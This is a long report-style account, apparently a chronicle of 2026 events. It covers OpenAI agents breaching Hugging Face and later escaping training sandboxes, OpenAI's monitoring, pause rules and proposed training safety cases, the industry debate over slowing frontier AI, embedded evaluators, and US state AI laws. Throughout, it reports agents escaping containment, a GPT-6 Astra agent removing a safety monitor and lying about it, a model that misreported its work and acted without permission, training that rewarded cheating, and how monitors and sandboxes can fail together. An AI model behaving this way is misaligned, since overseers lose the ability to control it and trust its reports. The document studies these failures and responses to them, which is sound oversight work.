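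| Agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face by 13 July, by OpenAI on 19–20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July, by OpenAI on 21 July | 5 and 10 |
| Agents exceed the limits of AISI's test | From 25 July | 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August | 4 August | 10 |
| A model breaks into a real website in Irregular's test | No date given | No date given | OpenAI, 29 July | 4 August | At least 6 |
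| A model in training gets limited internet access | 20 September | 20 September | No date given | By 29 September | At most 9 |

Events that an outside organisation knew about became public within about ten days of the event or of the organisation's report to OpenAI. The two that only OpenAI knew about became public after two and three months, in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face's announcement therefore did more than any reporting duty to make the earlier events public. OpenAI may have thought those events minor, but that is a reason not to leave the decision to disclose to the company alone. In the September case OpenAI detected the problem itself and announced it quickly, though by then reporters and governments were paying close attention.

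OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity more broadly. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Stronger isolation and monitoring

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model five days later. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, set out more lasting changes. Model-written code now had to run in stronger sandboxes. Riskier work also had to sit behind several network barriers, so that breaking one would not be enough to reach the internet. The strictest requirements applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI thought might have reached its "Critical" level for hacking.

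OpenAI already had software that checked some models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. OpenAI extended it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

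The monitoring system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. This rule addresses the decision of 27 June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue. It also reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers could not meet. Pausing within an hour would probably have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed nearly 13 hours to gain broad control. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the company made that calculation itself, knowing what to look for.

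The rules became stricter in the autumn. On 23 October OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would train without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can browse without touching real sites. By November, work would stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and staff could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release.

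The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Irregular paused the affected tests and started writing guidance for other testers. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside evaluators on scope, internet access and stopping conditions. A norm may be forming, since two leading developers restricted their models' internet access within weeks of each other, but each could also have been responding to its own incidents.

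Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI's less drastic plan is to keep training offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not say what improvements would qualify. OpenAI can therefore relax the rule without meeting any published test.

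### The limits of the outside investigation

METR and Redwood gave the public an account of the breach that did not come solely from OpenAI, and it differed from the company's account of why the agents attacked. But OpenAI limited their inquiry to 7–13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) based its account of those warnings on OpenAI's own report. OpenAI also redacted parts of the investigators' report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

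The NTSB could investigate Uber's staffing and training as well as the last six seconds before the crash in Tempe. METR now wants a similarly broad inquiry into AI incidents. The Decoder reports that such an inquiry would examine which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the company's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take months. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI investigated the effects of its own training and chose which findings to publish, so outsiders have the most difficulty checking the part of the explanation that matters most for future models.

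### Two pauses in training

In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. OpenAI published the kinds of evidence it wanted before starting the largest run, but did not publish a threshold that the evidence had to meet. The breach was only one reason for the pause, since early signs of Astra's hacking ability had appeared at about the same time.

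The second pause came in response to a single incident on 20 September, when a model in training used an error in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and assigned teams of agents to attack its research systems from inside. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that isolate agents from the underlying computers, and a way to pass messages between machines that had no network connection.

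OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, but gave its full explanation only on 23 October. It had repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while staying hidden from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The same statement says that agents did reach the live internet during the exercise, so OpenAI was claiming only that escape had become difficult or conspicuous, not that it was impossible.

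OpenAI also decided on its own to restart. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI says the later pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic says its own six-week delay in training new models was unrelated to any safety incident, so it belongs with the wider calls for a slowdown rather than with OpenAI's pauses.

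### What a safety case for training must show

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Here the stated use is the training itself, so the developer would have to argue that the run will not harm anyone before knowing exactly what model it will produce. Most earlier safety frameworks concentrated on whether a finished model was fit to release.

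The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of the argument. The first is that training will not teach the model to misbehave. Developers would use agents and human reviewers to find faulty tasks, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and track whether models can detect tests. Scoring programs should not have access to the model's written reasoning. Otherwise the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly, and the monitors would lose their best evidence.

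The second part is that the model could not escape the sandbox if it tried. Developers would test this by having versions of the model from the same run attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach. The third is that staff would notice an attempt and stop it. This requires live monitoring, an automatic pause for serious alerts, and records that an agent cannot alter.

The three parts support one another only if they don't fail together. Suppose a model tries to escape in one task out of 1,000, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and monitors miss one success in 10. If these failures are independent, one task in a million ends in an unnoticed escape (1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10). That may still be too many for a company that runs millions of tasks. If a model that can break the sandbox can also disable the monitors, they will miss nearly every success, and the rate of unnoticed escapes approaches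 one in 100,000. A convincing safety case would need evidence about how likely the safeguards are to fail together, as well as a score for each one.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review each safety case, and that any one of them could veto the run. Managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The automatic pause would not have helped on 27 June, because staff responded to the alert and decided to continue.

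OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not later use of the model by staff or customers. By late October the company said it was already using safety cases to decide whether training could proceed, and had made attacks by its own agents part of the evidence. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas in aviation and nuclear power the people who accept a safety case usually include a regulator, who does not lose money when a project is late.

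### Which changes address the cause

| What went wrong | Main change | Does it address the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating and probing | Scoring that penalises both, and more training on staying within bounds | Yes, if it works, but outsiders have little means of checking |
| Some tasks had no known solution | Proposed cleaning and review of training tasks | Partly. It covers the faulty tasks in May, but ExploitGym was an evaluation |
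| A shared service gave agents a way out | Removal of the service, stronger sandboxes and offline training | It removes the opportunity but not the tendency to look for one |
| Staff saw an alert and let the test continue | A pause unless they can rule out danger within 30 minutes | Yes |
| Other organisations and the public heard late | Clearer responsibility for notifying those affected | No. It limits the damage after a breach |

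The escape on 20 September was the first test of these changes. Containment failed again, after two months of work on it, and for an unremarkable reason. But OpenAI stopped training on the same day, whereas 55 days had passed between the agents' first confirmed unauthorised internet access in May and the final shutdown of ExploitGym. The faster response is the clearest improvement so far, though it is little evidence of whether the models had become less inclined to attempt an escape.

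The next incident was more worrying because offline training would not have prevented it. In October, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor and then lied about it. The agent was doing internal coding work rather than taking a hacking test, and employees use such agents on real systems. OpenAI can close network routes once it finds them, and its staff and agents have found many. Changing what training rewards is slower and harder to verify, and OpenAI wrote in November that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research.

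## Slowing AI development: from the 2023 open letter to the delays of 2026

OpenAI paused its training in 2026 after agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. By then, researchers and campaigners had been asking developers for more than three years to slow down before such a failure occurred.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use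 the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

The open letter took part of its argument from OpenAI, which had written a month earlier that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth in computing power used to build new models. The signatories said that this point had come.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the open letter. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter was published. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. According to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance and did not explain where developers needed to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Sundar Pichai, Google's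 chief executive, saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. The letter gave developers no way to check that their rivals had stopped, and nobody could be certain before training a system that it would be more powerful than GPT-4. A company that stopped alone would also have fallen behind. Anthropic already had some experience of this, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. It finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei still suspected he had made the right decision, but said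 it was "not totally clear-cut".

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't commit them to any specific action.

The Future of Life Institute's next statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The three laboratory heads had been willing to sign a warning about the danger, but they did not sign this statement, which called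 for a measure that would have stopped their own work.

### Employees as norm entrepreneurs

Developers can ignore outsiders more easily than their own researchers, whom rivals are eager to hire. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

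Until a few weeks before the letter, departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, had refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. California's SB 53 later gave legal protection to some employees who report catastrophic risks.

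In July 2026 a much larger group signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Inc. Russia counts 1,178 signatories employed at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to support international work on ways of slowing frontier development if that became necessary. Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain their support. Signing a letter that one's employer supports takes little courage, but managers could see from the number of signatures how widely their staff shared the concern.

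Resigning costs an employee more than signing a letter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in early September, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. The blogger thezvi calls him the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people start to voice opinions they already held because others have done so. That may overstate his influence, since more than a thousand employees had already signed the letter in July. A preference cascade differs from a norm cascade, because people can agree that development is too fast without any company slowing down.

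David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI that autumn after three and a half years, made a more practical complaint. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches. In his resignation essay he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted laboratories to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one human error could not cause a disaster. He also wanted, before anyone builds significantly more capable models, new science on how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching.

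Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed with the core of Robinson's critique. Miles Brundage, who had defended the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, responded that he regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", releasing models early and learning from their use. He thought it had become an excuse for selling products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed, arguing that if models were now too dangerous to scale much further, people had found this out through iterative deployment.

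### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, within days of Coxon's departure. He called on developers to slow the improvement of their models enough for safety work to keep up, and proposed three steps.

1. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of development together.
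3. The United States would seek international coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to taking it. This went slightly further than its pledge from earlier in the year, which applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the call, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also lists Google DeepMind as a supporter. Altman's support is the most informative because he had criticised the 2023 letter. He began to change his position in July, when he said on a podcast that the Hugging Face breach was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". The breach seems to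 have changed his mind, although by then he also had to consider the worries of more than a thousand employees across the industry.

His version of slowing down was mild. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he explains that "pacing" means going more slowly than would otherwise be possible, rather than "stopping", because safety cases and monitoring take work. By that definition, any developer that adds a time-consuming check is pacing itself, even if its models are improving faster than ever.

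Antitrust law made a stronger agreement difficult, since competitors who jointly hold back their products may be colluding. In July Altman said the main problem was finding a way to slow down without appearing to collude or letting the largest developers shut out competitors. By September he thought laboratories could start without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. He also welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*.

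### How embedded evaluators work

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The evaluators can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the models' architecture, because they may also work for other developers. METR's team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

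The most contentious question was what the evaluators could publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this, but that Anthropic later became more flexible. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

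Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and most will have less freedom than METR, the only one with the top tier's employee-like access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

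Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because outsiders can't see enough of the risk. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. He argues that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

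METR also has less authority than a bank regulator, because a bank does not choose its regulator, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens for free use of their models. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore make METR's other research harder. thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has already weakened in practice because laboratories have intellectual property to protect. Even so, METR can contradict the company in public, and a separate review it published in November suggests it will.

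### Twice as fast as a year earlier

A METR team worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

The main measurement came from an Anthropic index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for a public model, Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to those newer models. Someone with access only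 to public models would have underestimated the acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without this help. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them about 12 times as productive, because people had answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much.

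The estimate may be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But the people producing the estimate were not looking for a large effect. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

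In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed survey of staff. In November, METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

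The company that had led the call for a slower pace was therefore developing its models faster than ever. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together, so this was not quite hypocrisy, but two months after his first essay the data showed no sign of a slowdown.

### A shelved model and a delayed one

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

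OpenAI had found these faults in its own tests, before the model harmed any customer. That makes the decision a better example of advance restraint than the company's training pauses, which it says were a separate matter. But according to the report, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model and train it differently. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, so customers already had a recent product. Altman described the decision as in the normal course of business. A model that deceives its users is a poor product, so OpenAI might have withheld it even without any norm of slowing down.

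On 30 November, in the second part of Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company said it wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

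Mynavi News reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continued. The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

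Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt if the company has judged the model safe to use internally. Amodei fears recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its own successor without human involvement and each generation arrives sooner than the last. The wait gives researchers time to study a model before it helps to build the next one.

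He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models in METR's study within about four months, so a 90-day wait, unlike a 14-day one, would often last longer than the gap between one model and the next. His other proposals for frontier developers include risk assessments before training and internal use, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, and powers to block a model whose safeguards do not match its abilities.

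A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter one. They called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", arguing that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. The limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each capability threshold, and common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

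OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word one chance in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. But Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from letting models reason for longer. The figures OpenAI shared came from its private code, so outsiders can't check them. Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, proposed no way of enforcing their limits.

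### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he thought the United States had to keep its lead over China. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei's call. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay supports leaving such decisions to each company, but a company under pressure from rivals might still decide to go ahead.

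Amodei's own figures lend some support to the argument about China. He thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay could use up between about 12 and 23 per cent of the lead. One such delay would leave most of the lead intact, but several in succession might not if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while restricting its supply of chips. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he supports three bills to tighten export controls. It is unclear whether China would cooperate on safety while the United States tries to hold back Chinese industry.

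Others distrust the people who would make the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also warns that rules only rich laboratories can afford would let them shut out competitors. Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would exempt most start-ups but would cover any that tried to catch up with Anthropic.

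Some critics think the measures are far too weak. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI, responding to an earlier Amodei essay in June, argued that governments had to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. The November proposals partly address this objection because they cover training and internal use, but they would bind only companies subject to American law. thezvi notes that Amodei promises to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely, but does not explain how he would recognise that. thezvi also doubts that anyone could write a risk-reporting duty that an unwilling company could not evade.

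The blog Tech Trenches makes the charge of self-interest. It points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. After its shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible leadership. WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. However, because a false prospectus carries legal risk, the earlier disclosure also suggests that Anthropic really did postpone something, and had decided to do so at least a month before the essay.

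### A norm cascade, or agreement on words

Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each cited their own decisions to hold back models. This is what we would expect if a norm cascade had begun and companies were competing to look responsible. The table separates the steps that required little sacrifice from those that required a lot.

| Step | Who has taken it | What they gave up | What outsiders can check |
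|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a slower pace | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI | Very little | The statements |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Anthropic. OpenAI has promised to | Some secrecy and control over publication | What METR publishes, apart from redactions |
| Shelving a finished model | OpenAI | One release, but not the base model | That the model was not released |
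| Delaying pretraining | Anthropic | At least six weeks | The mention in the prospectus, but not the original schedule |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve the next | Anthropic | Two weeks' use of each new model in such research | Only what the company or its evaluators disclose |

The endorsements look like a cascade. Most leading American developers backed Amodei within days of his first essay, including one whose chief executive had dismissed the same idea in 2023. The commitment to embedded evaluators may be the start of another cascade, since OpenAI made it in direct response to Anthropic. But no company has yet copied another's sacrifice. OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its tests, whereas Anthropic postponed one that it had not begun to train.

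When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google had begun releasing its Gemini 4 models by then, which may have counted as catching up. The episode illustrates why an informal truce is hard to keep.

Google is the critical adopter, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because a slowdown achieves little if a developer of its size does not join. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development Amodei most wants to slow.

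How much progress Anthropic lost through its delay also depends on the pace METR measured. Even if the company had made no progress for six weeks, a year at twice its former speed would still bring about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate (46/52 × 2). The real loss was probably less, since smaller research projects continued. METR's embedded staff are the outsiders best placed to determine the actual loss and whether Anthropic observes the 14-day wait, but they can publish the details only if Anthropic does not redact them.

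## Laws and industry bodies after the Hugging Face breach

No American law required Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a model in 2026. For more than a year, politicians in Washington had mostly argued about whether states should regulate AI at all. Much of the technology industry wanted federal law to override state law, known as preemption, because it would give companies a single set of rules. By the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, this dispute was well advanced, and lawmakers had already drafted many of the rules that people later connected with the breach.

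### States against Washington

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill. Senators of both parties evidently disliked the moratorium, but the vote did not commit any of them to a particular safety rule.

President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

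The administration also helped to defeat a bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had once worked at Google, wrote HB 286, which covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan if they ran a popular chatbot. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Despite the White House's opposition to his bill, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June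 with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

Illinois went further than Utah had tried to go. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began the breach. Like California's SB 53, it requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor gets access to all the material it needs, reports whether the company has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. State officials can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

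### Two Californian bills, before and after July

California had repeatedly failed to pass an audit requirement for AI. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists several bills that had lost their audit clauses, including SB 53 and the companion-chatbot law SB 243. Trade groups argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed methods or rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and by what standards.

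Two bills from February 2025 were meant to supply one. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 covered standards and the most expert auditors, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 created a public register of auditors. The table compares the last version of each bill before the breach with the law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. The enacted versions come from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

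| Subject | Before the breach | Signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813: who runs the scheme | A new seven-member commission | An existing department, the Government Operations Agency, advised by working groups |
| SB 813: standards | The commission writes a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced safety standard | The state writes neither. The agency considers existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an expert auditor |
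| SB 813: reasons to suspend an auditor | Five, including conflicts of interest and misleading reports | The same five, plus lapses in cybersecurity |
| SB 813: deadline | Commission in place by 1 July 2027 | Procedures and criteria ready by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 1405: registration | Auditors must enrol from 2027 | Nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, from 2029 |
| AB 1405: jobs with the audited company | None for 12 months before or after an audit | Auditors may not seek or accept one during an audit, and must avoid interests likely to impair their independence |
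| AB 1405: accountants | No special treatment | Licensed accountants can escape some duties if they meet certain conditions |

Both bills became weaker. Without a commission, California will decide who is competent to assess an AI system but will not define how safe the system should be. AB 1405 gained a clearer ban on unregistered auditors, but it starts two years later, and an auditor can now join the company as soon as the audit ends.

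### What the breach changed in California

The ideas for both laws predate the breach. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that in January the bill already relied on a commission and "independent verification organizations", its term for the expert auditors. Bauer-Kahan's new version of AB 1405 is harder to date. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2025) shows that on 28 July 2026 the bill had not moved since the previous August, so legislators adopted the rewrite after the breach. But according to the committee's analysis of 1 July, she was already planning to turn the bill into a "robust registry".

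The breach did not make the wording stricter either. Legislators amended SB 813 on 13, 24 and 26 August. The first amendment came from the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills cost, so legislators may have removed the commission to save money. Its removal also addressed a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce, which had argued that no seven people could have expertise in every industry that uses AI. The added clause on cybersecurity may reflect the summer's events, since a configuration error at Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside testers, had let a model break into a real website. The clause is sensible, but it concerns the auditor's security rather than the developer's.

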